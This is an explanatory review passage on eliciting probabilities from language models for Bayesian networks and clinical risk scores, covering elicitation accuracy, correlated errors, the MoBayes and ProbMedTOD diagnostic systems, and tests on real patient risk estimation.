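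The best of the simple baselines gave every possibility equal probability. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all did better, so their numbers contained real information. The advantage disappeared when the researchers randomly swapped the names of the variables. Using the probability that a model assigned to the word "true" as the estimate was worse than generating random numbers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than ordinary models from the same companies.

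The published tables aren't all based on data. Some contain experts' estimates, and others contain numbers made up for testing. For those tables, a low error shows only that the language model's numbers are close to the ones someone chose. The networks are also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

Nafar and colleagues then combined the elicited numbers with data by treating each one as if it came from a small imaginary sample. If the language model's estimate is q, the imaginary sample has α cases, and c of n real cases are positive, the combined estimate is

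(α × q + c) / (α + n)

If the language model's estimate is 20%, α is 10, and two of five real patients have the symptom, the combined estimate is (2 + 2)/15, or about 27%. As n grows, the real cases increasingly determine the estimate.

Updating the language model's elicited tables with real cases helped most when there were between 3 and 30 cases. Elicited tables updated with only three cases were closer to the published ones than tables made from 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, tables made from the data alone did best.

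The researchers also used such networks to classify cases in nine real datasets. The table shows average scores for GPT-4o's numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned graphs came from the full training data, so the scores in the learned-graph column somewhat overstate performance in the rows with ten cases.

| Source of the probabilities | Learned graph | Naive Bayes graph |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.57 | 0.61 |
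| 10 cases only | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10 cases and language model | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All training cases only | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All training cases and language model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On average, ten real cases gave better results than GPT-4o's numbers alone, but combining the two did nearly as well as using the full data. There were also some bad failures that the averages don't show. On a dataset that uses votes in the US Congress to predict each member's party, GPT-4o's numbers scored 0.24 with the learned graph, far below the 0.52 from random guessing. Adding ten real cases raised the score to 0.85.

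Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) reached a similar estimate of a guess's value in *OpenEstimate*. They asked six language models for averages in unusual subgroups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. A guess was worth about five observations drawn from the group. Combining it with a few real observations usually gave a better estimate than those observations alone, but for health statistics the benefit was gone once there were 30 observations.

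Nafar and colleagues acknowledge that beating a uniform guess doesn't make elicited numbers good enough for medicine or industrial safety. They recommend treating the numbers as initial estimates.

### Ranges that are much too narrow

An initial estimate does less harm if it comes with a range that reflects its uncertainty. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics with 95% ranges. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help. In a small additional test, web search made the models' estimates less accurate overall.

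The errors also tended to be underestimates. For percentages from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A diagnostic network built from such answers would consistently assign common conditions probabilities that are too low.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the widths with conformal prediction, which requires some questions with known answers. For each of these questions, they divided the model's error by the width of its stated range, then found the ratio that about 95% of the questions fell below. If that ratio is 1.5, an estimate of 15% with a stated range of 10% to 20% gets a new range of 0% to 30%. In most tests, the new ranges contained the true answer close to 95% of the time. The method works only if new questions resemble the old ones, and it doesn't change the estimate itself, so it can't correct one that is too low.

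### Starting values for small regressions

Zou and Liu's *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) is the most careful test of elicited numbers so far. It studies regression, which predicts an outcome, such as a house price, by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. Data on only 20 houses would leave the coefficients very uncertain, so a Bayesian regression starts with a prior guess for each and updates it using the data. The usual cautious guess is zero, meaning the feature has no effect.

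Zou and Liu had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supply the guesses instead. For every coefficient, each model gave a value, a standard deviation and a sentence of explanation. The researchers compared the resulting predictions with those of the best regression that started from zero, using 100 random splits of each dataset into training and test cases.

A language model may have seen a well-known dataset and its published coefficients in training. To check for this, Zou and Liu assembled 1,434 sales of New York homes from May and June 2026, after the models' training ended. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's starting values reduced prediction error by 5.8%. The benefit shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared with 100.

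The researchers also hid the names of the features. Claude then always answered zero for every coefficient, with a standard deviation of one, and Gemini's answers were close to zero. In another test, on the New York data, they gave the columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's answers followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. The models were therefore using what the features mean, although they could have been remembering how house prices worked in earlier years.

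The elicited values clearly helped on one of the four main regression problems, the New York homes. They helped slightly on two others and increased average error on a set of California house prices. On a set of breast tumours, Claude's values improved the predictions, but Gemini's made them worse.

Zou and Liu then applied Gemini's values to 18 outside problems, chosen by rules they had fixed in advance. The values reduced the error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four by 9% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions had little to do with how the data arose, which a user could perhaps have noticed, and the other two were real datasets. The losses were less common than the gains but much larger, which is a bad tradeoff when mistakes have serious consequences.

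### Why twenty answers were no better than one

Averaging a language model's repeated answers does little to improve accuracy when the answers share the same errors. Zou and Liu collected 20 answers from Gemini for each of three problems, and the average was no closer to the true coefficients than a single answer. The errors of different answers were almost the same, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Rewording the prompt or switching between Claude and Gemini didn't help either.

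Much of the shared error came from confusing a feature's own effect with its overall association with price. The coefficient for bathrooms should give the effect of an extra bathroom when size stays the same, but the models tended to report how much more homes with an extra bathroom sell for overall. Larger homes tend to have more bathrooms and cost more, so a regression that adds this figure to the effect of size counts size twice. On the California data, this kind of confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error. Telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed barely helped.

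If the errors of K answers each have a standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the error of the average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 20 answers cuts an error of 10 points to 2.2. If their correlation is 0.95, averaging 20 answers cuts it only to 9.8, and averaging a million would still leave it above 9.7.

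The damage comes from treating the answers as independent anyway. Take the patient from the Leeds example with pain in the lower right abdomen but no guarding. Suppose guarding occurs in 60% of appendicitis cases, but a language model always gives about 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other numbers are the same as before.

| Source of the frequency | Guarding in appendicitis | Probability that this patient has appendicitis |
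|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 60% | 40% |
| One answer, 95% range | 55% to 95% | 8% to 43% |
| Twenty answers pooled as independent | 71% to 79% | 26% to 33% |

The range from one answer is wide, but it includes the truth. Pooling keeps the same bias and removes most of the stated uncertainty, so the surgeon gets a precise but wrong answer. Zou and Liu found the same problem when they pooled Gemini's real answers as independent. On a diabetes dataset, regions that should have contained the true coefficients 90% of the time did so 76% of the time with one answer and 10% with twenty. On one version of the California data, coverage fell from 42% to zero. Averaging the values without shrinking the uncertainty prevented this drop in coverage but did not make the values more accurate.

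Voting has a similar weakness, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate even between models from different companies, and more strongly between more accurate models, so newer models may not solve the problem.

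Choosing a diverse group of models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. Most of the frontier-model evidence on this point concerns questions with a single right answer. Zou and Liu took only three answers per problem from Claude, and the 20-answer test used only the cheaper Gemini model.

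### Limiting the damage

A better use of a few real cases is to let them decide how far to trust the elicited values. Zou and Liu choose the strength of the prior that makes the observed data most probable. When the features are uncorrelated, this has a simple form. The final estimate moves from the elicited values towards the values estimated from the data by a fraction

1 − (expected squared sampling error / average squared gap)

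where the gap is the difference between the elicited and data-based values. If the fraction is negative, the elicited values stand. Suppose sampling error alone would produce a squared gap of 0.05. If the actual figure is 0.06, the two sources nearly agree, and the estimate moves only 17% of the way towards the data. If it is 0.20, the estimate moves 75% of the way.

Zou and Liu tested how well this limits harm on an artificial problem with random coefficients that the language model had no information about. When the data determined how much to trust the elicited values, those values did about a quarter as much harm as under a standard cautious prior. The result was similar on a real air-quality dataset, where the increase in error fell from 17.5% to 4.3%. The drawback is that good elicited values help slightly less.

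Another remedy is to run two regressions, one starting from the elicited values and one from zero, and average their predictions, weighting each by how probable it made the observed data. If both start with equal weight and the data were four times as probable under the regression starting from zero, that regression gets 80% of the weight. This mixture did even less harm on the artificial problem, and kept about 90% of the benefit on the diabetes and New York data. Across all the outside tests, its error was never more than 7.5% above the best alternative's. The error of a rule that accepted or rejected the elicited values outright was up to 13.9% above, because it accepted some harmful values. But 20 cases are often too few to show which regression is better. On the artificial problem, the one starting from the misleading values still had about half the weight.

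Both remedies require real outcomes, which a developer lacks when the whole table comes from a language model. The developer can still find out which numbers matter by varying each one over a plausible range and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose the surgeon in the Leeds example would operate if the probability of appendicitis were above 35%. If the frequency of guarding comes from a single elicited answer, the patient's probability could be anywhere from 8% to 43%. The frequency could therefore change the decision, so it is worth counting. Records of 400 past appendicitis patients would narrow the frequency to between 55% and 65% and the patient's probability to between 37% and 43%, which is enough to justify the operation. If the surgeon's threshold were 5%, the whole original range would justify operating, so counting would be unnecessary.

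The developer should use wider ranges for this check than the language model gives, since the model's ranges are usually far too narrow. The developer should also vary related numbers together rather than one at a time, because a language model that exaggerates one textbook symptom will probably exaggerate the others.

### What the explicit model still adds

A network whose numbers come from a language model contains no information about patients beyond what the language model supplied. If the language model's own diagnosis agrees with the network's, the agreement is weak confirmation, because both may rest on the same mistaken assumption about guarding. Counting it as a second opinion repeats the pooling error.

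The network can still be more accurate than the language model that filled it in, just as equations that imitated the judges in Dawes's work were more accurate than the judges themselves. BIRD's results on paired conditions fit that pattern. But the gain isn't reliable, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse when it used the network it had built.

The stronger argument for such a network is that people can correct it, as DXplain's developers can correct a faulty disease profile. If a hospital finds that guarding occurs in 60% of its appendicitis patients, it can replace the network's figure of 75% without changing anything else, and the correction applies to every later patient. People can also use the list of factors to see what is missing from a case. Feng and colleagues used BIRD to find the most important factor that a description left out and turn it into a question. Crowd workers preferred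 BIRD's question 53% of the time and the language model's own question 33% of the time.

These advantages justify building the network, but always accepting its answer is justified only after someone has run it on past patients with known diagnoses and shown that it beats the language model alone. Those patients' records can also provide the first counts to replace the elicited numbers, as long as the developers set some records aside for the test.

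## MoBayes: the language model talks, a Bayesian module decides

Kesmen and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL and elsewhere released MoBayes in April 2026. It is the clearest recent example of full deference. A language model talks to the patient, while a Bayesian module chooses the questions, calculates the probabilities and decides whether to give a diagnosis. The language model never receives the probabilities, so it can't override them. Doctors resented having to type cases into older diagnostic programs, which MoBayes avoids by collecting the information through conversation.

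For the main tests, the module used a table of frequencies for 49 diseases and 314 findings. Kesmen and colleagues counted these frequencies in about a million records from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients. The module applies naive Bayes, as the Leeds program did.

### One question and its answer

The patient starts by describing the complaint, and the language model extracts whatever findings it can. After that, the module asks about one finding at a time, choosing the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

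H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the current probabilities of the diseases. Two equally likely diseases have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis has an entropy of 0. For each finding it hasn't asked about, the module works out the probabilities it would reach after every possible answer. Then

expected information gain = H now − average H after the answer

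where the average weights each answer by how likely it is.

Suppose only pneumonia and bronchitis are possible, each with a probability of 50%, and the module can select a question about either fever or a cough. The frequencies in the table are invented.

| Finding | Frequency in pneumonia | Frequency in bronchitis | Pneumonia if "yes" | Pneumonia if "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
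| Fever | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Cough | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% | 0.01 bits |

Most people with either disease cough, so the module selects fever as the finding to ask about. The language model puts the question into ordinary words. It receives the name of the finding, the allowed answers and whether the module's confidence is low, medium or high. The confidence level should affect only the language model's tone.

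Simple pattern matching handles a plain "yes" or "no". For less clear replies, the language model picks the closest allowed answer and one of five confidence labels. Each label has a fixed weight c: 1 for a clear answer, then 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. The module multiplies the probability of each disease by a softened likelihood,

c × P(answer given the disease) + (1 − c)

and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

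If the patient replies "I think so", c is 0.5. The softened likelihoods are 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.6 for bronchitis. Their ratio is 1.5, compared with 4 for a clear "yes", so the probability of pneumonia rises to 60% instead of 80%.

If the reply doesn't answer the question, the language model asks again. The module asks every patient at least 12 questions. After that, it commits to the most probable disease as soon as that disease's probability reaches a threshold, and it abstains if no disease reaches the threshold before the question limit.

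The softening formula assumes that patients with the symptom always give this answer, and that patients without it give the same answer with probability 1 − c. That is reasonable for fever but not for rarer, more striking symptoms. Suppose 20% of people with one disease cough up blood, and 1% of people with another. A clear "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 20. With a weight c of 0.8, the ratio drops to 1.7, because the formula assumes that a fifth of the people who have never coughed up blood would say they had.

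The formula has the opposite problem with clear answers, which it treats as infallible. If 5% of patients without the symptom are recorded as having it, the right weight is 0.95 and the likelihood ratio is about 4, not 20. Developers could measure that error rate for each finding and use it to set the weights, but Kesmen and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

### Small models with the module, large models alone

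Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on simulated patients, each played by a language model that had the patient's record. They ran DDXPlus cases with two simulators and also used AgentClinic, a set of cases adapted from US medical licensing questions. The table compares small language models that use the module against larger models from the same family working alone. Each figure is the percentage of 50 patients for whom the system ranked the right disease first, including patients it declined to diagnose.

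| With the module / alone | DDXPlus, first simulator | DDXPlus, second simulator | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano / GPT-5.4 | 78 / 60 | 80 / 58 | 76 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 / 60 | 84 / 60 | 78 / 66 |
| Llama-4-Scout / Llama-4-Maverick | 56 / 56 | 80 / 46 | 68 / 56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B / GPT-OSS-120B | 60 / 40 | 50 / 54 | 50 / 48 |

The small model with the module did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. A consultation cost 1.4 cents with GPT-5.4-nano and the module, and 19.6 cents with GPT-5.4 alone.

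Fifty patients is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is 66% to 90% for the first figure of 78%, and 46% to 72% for the 60% beside it. In three of the paper's experiments on 50 DDXPlus cases, MoBayes got 78%, 76% and 70% right with what appears to be the same configuration. The 18-point advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Difficult patients

The simulated patients could also be overanxious, distrustful, dazed or long-winded. The table shows how often each system gave a diagnosis and how often those diagnoses were correct.

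| Patient | Module: gave a diagnosis | Module: right when it did | Language model alone: gave a diagnosis | Language model alone: right when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 96% | 81% | 78% | 64% |
| Overanxious | 96% | 79% | 40% | 80% |
| Distrustful | 96% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Dazed | 96% | 71% | 48% | 50% |
| Long-winded | 100% | 72% | 64% | 56% |

Kesmen and colleagues say the language model's performance collapsed. With dazed and long-winded patients, its diagnoses were right less often than MoBayes's, but it gave fewer of them and misdiagnosed no more patients overall. With overanxious and distrustful patients, it was just as accurate as MoBayes when it gave a diagnosis, but it usually abstained. It was instructed not to guess without enough evidence, whereas the researchers had picked a threshold for MoBayes that made it give nearly everyone a diagnosis. A different prompt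 might have closed much of that gap.

It is also unclear which language model this was. It is GPT-5.4 in the main text and GPT-5.4-nano in the appendix, but the figures for cooperative patients match those reported elsewhere for GPT-5.4. If the difficult patients talked to the smaller model, some of the decline comes from the change of model.

### Choosing when to abstain

As the threshold rises, the module diagnoses fewer patients, but a larger share of its diagnoses is usually correct. The table shows this trade-off between coverage (the share of patients diagnosed) and accuracy on the 50 DDXPlus cases with the first simulator.

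| Threshold | GPT-5.4-nano: coverage | GPT-5.4-nano: accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: coverage | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 81% | 96% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 66% | 88% |
| 95% | 64% | 88% | 58% | 97% |

A hospital can pick a row of this table without retraining anything, an advantage over a language model that abstains for reasons nobody can adjust. But the module's probabilities are less trustworthy than they look. The researchers tried six language models as readers, and diagnoses to which the module assigned a probability of at least 95% were right 83% to 97% of the time, depending on the reader. The figure exceeded 95% only with Gemini.

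For their main comparisons, Kesmen and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each reader to maximise the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/coverage). They chose the thresholds on the same cases they used for scoring, which inflates the harmonic mean. This hardly affects the 78% figure, because GPT-5.4-nano with the module also gets 78% right with no threshold. The larger problem is that the harmonic mean penalises abstention heavily. The best threshold for GPT-5.4-nano was 20%, so MoBayes could commit to a diagnosis to which it assigned only a 20% probability.

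A single threshold for every disease also does not account for how dangerous the alternatives are. Suppose the module gives bronchitis 85% and a blood clot in the lung 12%. With an 80% threshold, it commits to bronchitis, but a 12% chance of a clot is easily enough to justify a scan. A doctor therefore needs to see all the probabilities, even when the module has committed to one diagnosis.

### Is the gain architectural?

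Kesmen and colleagues argue that MoBayes does better because it separates language from probability. It may instead do better because its Bayesian module had better information, and DDXPlus gave the module a lot. In *DDXPlus*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate the patients. Once the program has fixed a patient's disease, age and sex, it draws the findings independently of one another, which is nearly the assumption naive Bayes makes. They also discarded patients whose disease an existing rule-based program had failed to list, so some of the most confusing cases are missing.

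The module's table came from the same generator as the test patients, which largely rules out double counting and a prior from the wrong hospital. The main remaining danger is reading errors. GPT-5.4, by contrast, had to diagnose these artificial patients from what it had learned about real ones.

The researchers ran a control experiment to test the two explanations. GPT-5.4 wrote the table for 18 diseases and, in a separate step, supplied the symptom probabilities for generating 50 patients. They repeated this with Gemini 3.1. The module therefore had no information that the large model lacked. The figures are the percentage of patients for whom each system ranked the right disease first.

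| | GPT-5.4's table and patients | Gemini 3.1's table and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 52 | 62 |
| Small model with the module | 70 | 64 |
| Large model alone | 72 | 70 |
| Module given every finding correctly | 76 | 74 |

By these figures, MoBayes no longer outperforms the large models in this setting, although the paper concludes that it still does. The module helped GPT-5.4-nano a great deal but barely helped Gemini's small model. The test also favored naive Bayes, because the program that generated the patients drew each finding independently.

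Kesmen and colleagues point out that the large models did worse than MoBayes on rare diseases, even though those models had supplied its probabilities. GPT-5.4 had a harmonic-mean score of 75 there, against 84 for MoBayes. But on common diseases GPT-5.4 scored 95 and MoBayes 83, and the pattern was the same with Gemini. Separating the language model from the decision seems to change which patients the system gets wrong more than how many.

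Saley and colleagues provide further evidence that information matters. On DDXPlus patients, the small model Qwen3 8B was 48% accurate with a network built by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 63% accurate with one derived from a million DDXPlus records. The language model and the design were the same, so the 15-point gain came from the network's contents.

A table also transfers badly to patients it wasn't made for. When MoBayes used GPT-5.4's table on the patients generated by Gemini, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, and in the reverse swap it fell from 64% to 42%. Only about half of the patients' findings had an entry in the other model's table. Where the tables overlapped, their probabilities agreed closely, but the two models may share mistakes.

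The researchers also compared MoBayes with other diagnostic systems, nearly all running on GPT-5.4-nano, on 100 cases per benchmark. On DDXPlus, MoBayes ranked the right disease first for 82% of patients with one simulator and 81% with the other, while the best other systems reached 60% and 56%. Giving the language model the list of possible diseases, without the table, didn't close the gap.

AgentClinic has no large set of records to count, so GPT-5.4-nano wrote the table for MoBayes. A version of the rival system MEDDxAgent scored 89 on the harmonic mean, against 83 for MoBayes. It diagnosed every patient and was right 80% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano scored 84 when it was simply told to reason step by step.

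Together these results support a narrower claim than the paper's. A module with a good table can make a cheap language model about as accurate as an expensive one, but to clearly beat the expensive model, it seems to need information that the expensive model lacks. A hospital with thousands of its own diagnosed patients has such information. Newer models also leave less room for improvement. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70% of Saley and colleagues' DDXPlus patients right on its own, though with a different simulator.

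### Unlisted diseases and unrequested facts

Like the Leeds program, MoBayes can only diagnose diseases in its table. Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe abstention as a safety valve, but every patient in their tests had a listed disease, so they did not test whether MoBayes abstains when a patient's disease is unlisted.

It will often fail, because the module only compares the listed diseases with one another. Suppose the list contains just pneumonia and bronchitis, but the patient has tuberculosis. She reports three independent findings, each present in 80% of people with pneumonia and 20% of those with bronchitis. The odds of pneumonia against bronchitis rise from 1 to 4³ = 64, so the module gives pneumonia a 98% probability and commits to that diagnosis.

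Adding an entry for "something else" doesn't help much. If that entry has a prior probability of 10% and each finding has a 50% chance of occurring under it, the module still assigns pneumonia a probability of 93%. The module abstains reliably only when the unlisted disease doesn't resemble any listed one, and a doctor would probably have noticed those cases anyway. Someone or something outside the module has to look for signs of other diseases. The language model could do that, but it would then need the power to stop a diagnosis, which isn't allowed under the strict separation.

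The module also discards facts that patients volunteer after their opening statement, recording only the answer to the current question. In a sample consultation in the paper, a patient with a collapsed lung is asked whether the pain feels like tugging, and replies that it is more of a "heartbreaking" pain. The module records "no" for tugging, and three questions later the patient is asked whether the pain is heartbreaking. A real patient might mention coughing up blood while answering a question about sleep, and might never be asked about it.

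Extracting findings from every reply, as the system already does with the opening statement, could fix this, but it would also create more chances to record symptoms the patient doesn't have. False symptoms are already the most common cause of failure. Across the six readers, MoBayes committed to 83 wrong diagnoses, and in 41 it had recorded "yes" more than twice for findings absent from the patient's record. Some of these errors came from the simulated patients, which occasionally made up symptoms, and others from the language model misreading their replies.

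### Reading the same text several times

*PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts armed conflict from news reports and models reading errors. A language model extracts factors from the text several times, and a Bayesian model treats these readings as noisy measurements of a hidden state. The forecast therefore reflects uncertainty about what the text says.

The fever question illustrates this. Suppose a reading of the notes is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the patient has a fever. One reading of "fever" then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 for pneumonia over bronchitis, instead of 4. If three readings agree and their errors are independent, the ratio rises to just under 4. It can never exceed 4, because the readings all concern the same fever. A program that counted them as three separate findings would multiply the three ratios together and get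 about 23.

But a language model's repeated readings of the same text probably share errors, as its repeated estimates do. If it misunderstands a phrase the same way every time, the ratio should stay at 2.8. Developers need some text that people have labelled to check whether the model makes such consistent errors.

After an extra calibration step, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.82 and an expected calibration error of 0.058 on a conflict benchmark. It can also give a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. The sets were meant to include the true outcome 90% of the time. They did so 90.8% of the time and contained 1.38 outcomes on average. If each forecast is yes or no and no set is empty, about 38% of the sets contained both answers, which amounts to abstaining.

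### Letting the language model keep the decision

ProbMedTOD, the system that Saley and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves much more to the language model than MoBayes does. After each reply from the patient, the language model checks for any mention of a symptom or risk factor. A search tool finds the ten closest terms of each relevant kind in the network's vocabulary, and the language model marks each as confirmed, denied or not mentioned. The network then updates its probabilities, but the language model chooses the next question and makes the final diagnosis, so it can use facts that the network doesn't represent.

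Saley and colleagues also tried choosing questions by expected information gain, as MoBayes does. On DDXPlus, this removed most of the network's benefit for Qwen3 8B. The model ranked the right disease first for 38% of patients, compared with 48% when it chose its own questions and 37% without the network. Only the weakest model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, did better with information gain. The rule scores each question on its own, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. It also scores questions by how well they separate all the diseases. Kesmen and colleagues found that giving extra weight to questions that separate the top three candidates raised accuracy from 76% to 88% on 50 patients.

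ProbMedTOD's tests also included simulated patients based on real hospital discharge notes. On 197 lung cases, the network raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 38% to 49% and left Gemini 3.8 Flash's about the same, at 63% and 64%. On 599 abdominal cases, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 79% to 75%.

Misleading shortlists explain much of this. Saley and colleagues scored each diagnosis 1 if the right disease came first on the system's list, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. When the network's shortlist for a DDXPlus patient included the right disease, using the network raised Gemini's average score by 0.05. For the 22% of patients whose shortlist left it out, using the network lowered the score by 0.23. Gemini could have overridden the network in those cases but often failed to, so the freedom to override gave only partial protection.

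### What a trial with real patients would have to measure

Simulated patients are a poor guide to how people use these systems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to get help from a language model or to a control group. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people with a language model identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. In 30 conversations the researchers read, people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Simulated conversations had not predicted these problems.

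That trial used old models, such as GPT-4o, but a patient who leaves out a symptom would mislead the Bayesian module too. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) compares the testing such systems need with clinical trials of new medicines.

For MoBayes, the trial should randomly assign patients to the same language model with or without the module, and include a group using the strongest model available. It should enrol everyone with the complaint, including people whose disease isn't on the list, and count confident wrong diagnoses among them separately. The researchers would have to set the threshold beforehand, using other patients, and follow everyone long enough to establish the true diagnosis.

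A clinician should also interview a sample of the patients independently. Comparing the clinician's findings with the ones the module recorded would show how often the language model enters a false symptom, misses a real one or omits something the patient volunteered. The researchers could then rerun the module on the clinician's findings to separate the harm caused by the language model's misreadings from the harm caused by errors in the module's table.

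Accuracy alone won't show whether patients benefit. The trial has to record whether people with urgent conditions got care in time, how many patients had needless tests, and what happened to those the module declined to diagnose. If those patients wait hours for a doctor, the threshold for abstaining should take that delay into account.

Such a trial has to be much larger than the existing tests. It would need about 100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 78% and 60%. A difference between 75% and 70% is more plausible against a strong language model, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,250 patients in each group.

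## Clinical risk scores: estimated, calculated or misread

The tests of MoBayes used only simulated patients. With risk scores, researchers can compare similar designs on real patients, because hospitals already use these scores and record what happens to the patients. A risk score is a small explicit model that combines a few facts about a patient into a probability or a category such as "high risk". A hospital can ask a language model to estimate the risk directly, have it extract the facts for a calculator, or leave doctors to find the facts and work out the score by hand.

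### Asking a language model for the risk

Language models did badly in early tests of direct estimation. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients as text. The researchers used two methods to get each model's estimate of the probability of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. They asked for a percentage, and they also measured the probability the model assigned to the answer "yes". Both methods had an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A conventional classifier trained on the same kind of data did better on all three conditions.

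The word probabilities fell between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient. Because 43% of the patients had sepsis, Mistral's expected calibration error for sepsis was still only 0.07, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.09. The stated percentages were erratic. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description.

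The language models' internal representations of the text nevertheless contained useful information. When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on them, it nearly matched the conventional classifier on sepsis. The models lacked a link between that information and real outcomes.

GPT-5.5 Thinking did much better in May 2026, though on a different task. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studied patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Over the next two weeks, some of these patients develop a shortage of blood to part of the brain, which can cause a stroke. GPT-5.5 and two experienced intensive care specialists estimated this risk from day 1 data, then again after adding data from day 3, and again after adding day 5. Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 60 developed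 the complication.

GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists. Ay and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 0.10, a generous margin. GPT-5.5 met this criterion at every stage, but it failed on the day-1 data when the researchers grouped its percentages into the four broad bands the specialists had used.

GPT-5.5's calibration was reasonable. Its Brier score was 0.18 to 0.19, which is better than the 0.21 from giving every patient the average risk of 30%. By day 5 it was overestimating somewhat, so when it gave a risk of 40%, the real risk was about 32%. Its confidence did not help identify which estimates to trust, because confidence averaged about 74% when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong.

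GPT-5.5 was also more cautious than the specialists. It rated as "low risk" 3% to 12% of the patients who went on to develop the complication, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. But it also gave that rating to only 31% of the patients who stayed well, while the specialists gave it to about 53%. In this group of patients, that meant roughly six fewer missed cases and 30 more people flagged unnecessarily, which is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about five times as bad as monitoring someone who doesn't need it. Following GPT-5.5 had about the same net benefit as following the specialists and, at low to moderate thresholds, a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one as high risk.

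SEBES, a grade for brain swelling on the first scan, did about as well by itself as any of them, with an AUROC of 0.72. GPT-5.5 received that grade along with dozens of other facts, and its AUROC on day 1 was 0.70. This rose to 0.75 by day 5, probably because some patients had already developed the complication by then. Among the 185 patients who had not, its AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.71 at all three stages.

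### Knowing a score without applying it

A language model can know a score perfectly and still apply it badly. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a score for the probability of a blood clot in the lung. The score adds up these points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart rate of 95 or more (75 to 94 counts 3) | 5 |
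| Pain on pressing the deep leg veins, with swelling of one leg | 4 |
| Previous clot in a leg or lung | 3 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Surgery or leg fracture within a month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Age over 65 | 1 |

A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 10 is intermediate and 11 or more is high. A 72-year-old with a heart rate of 104, pain in one leg and recent surgery gets 1 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 11 points, the minimum for high risk.

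There are only 384 combinations, so Heston and Hwang could test them all. They first asked Claude to assign points to each finding, without naming the score, and it gave the published values all 20 times. They then described each of the 384 patients and asked for one word: low, intermediate or high. One version of the prompt listed every finding as present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and said the patient had no others, so both versions contained the same information.

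| Average of two runs | Absent findings listed | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Same category as the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients called low-risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Correct total, where Claude applied the score and stated one | 52.8% | 91.8% |
| Different category on the second run | 26.6% | 22.9% |

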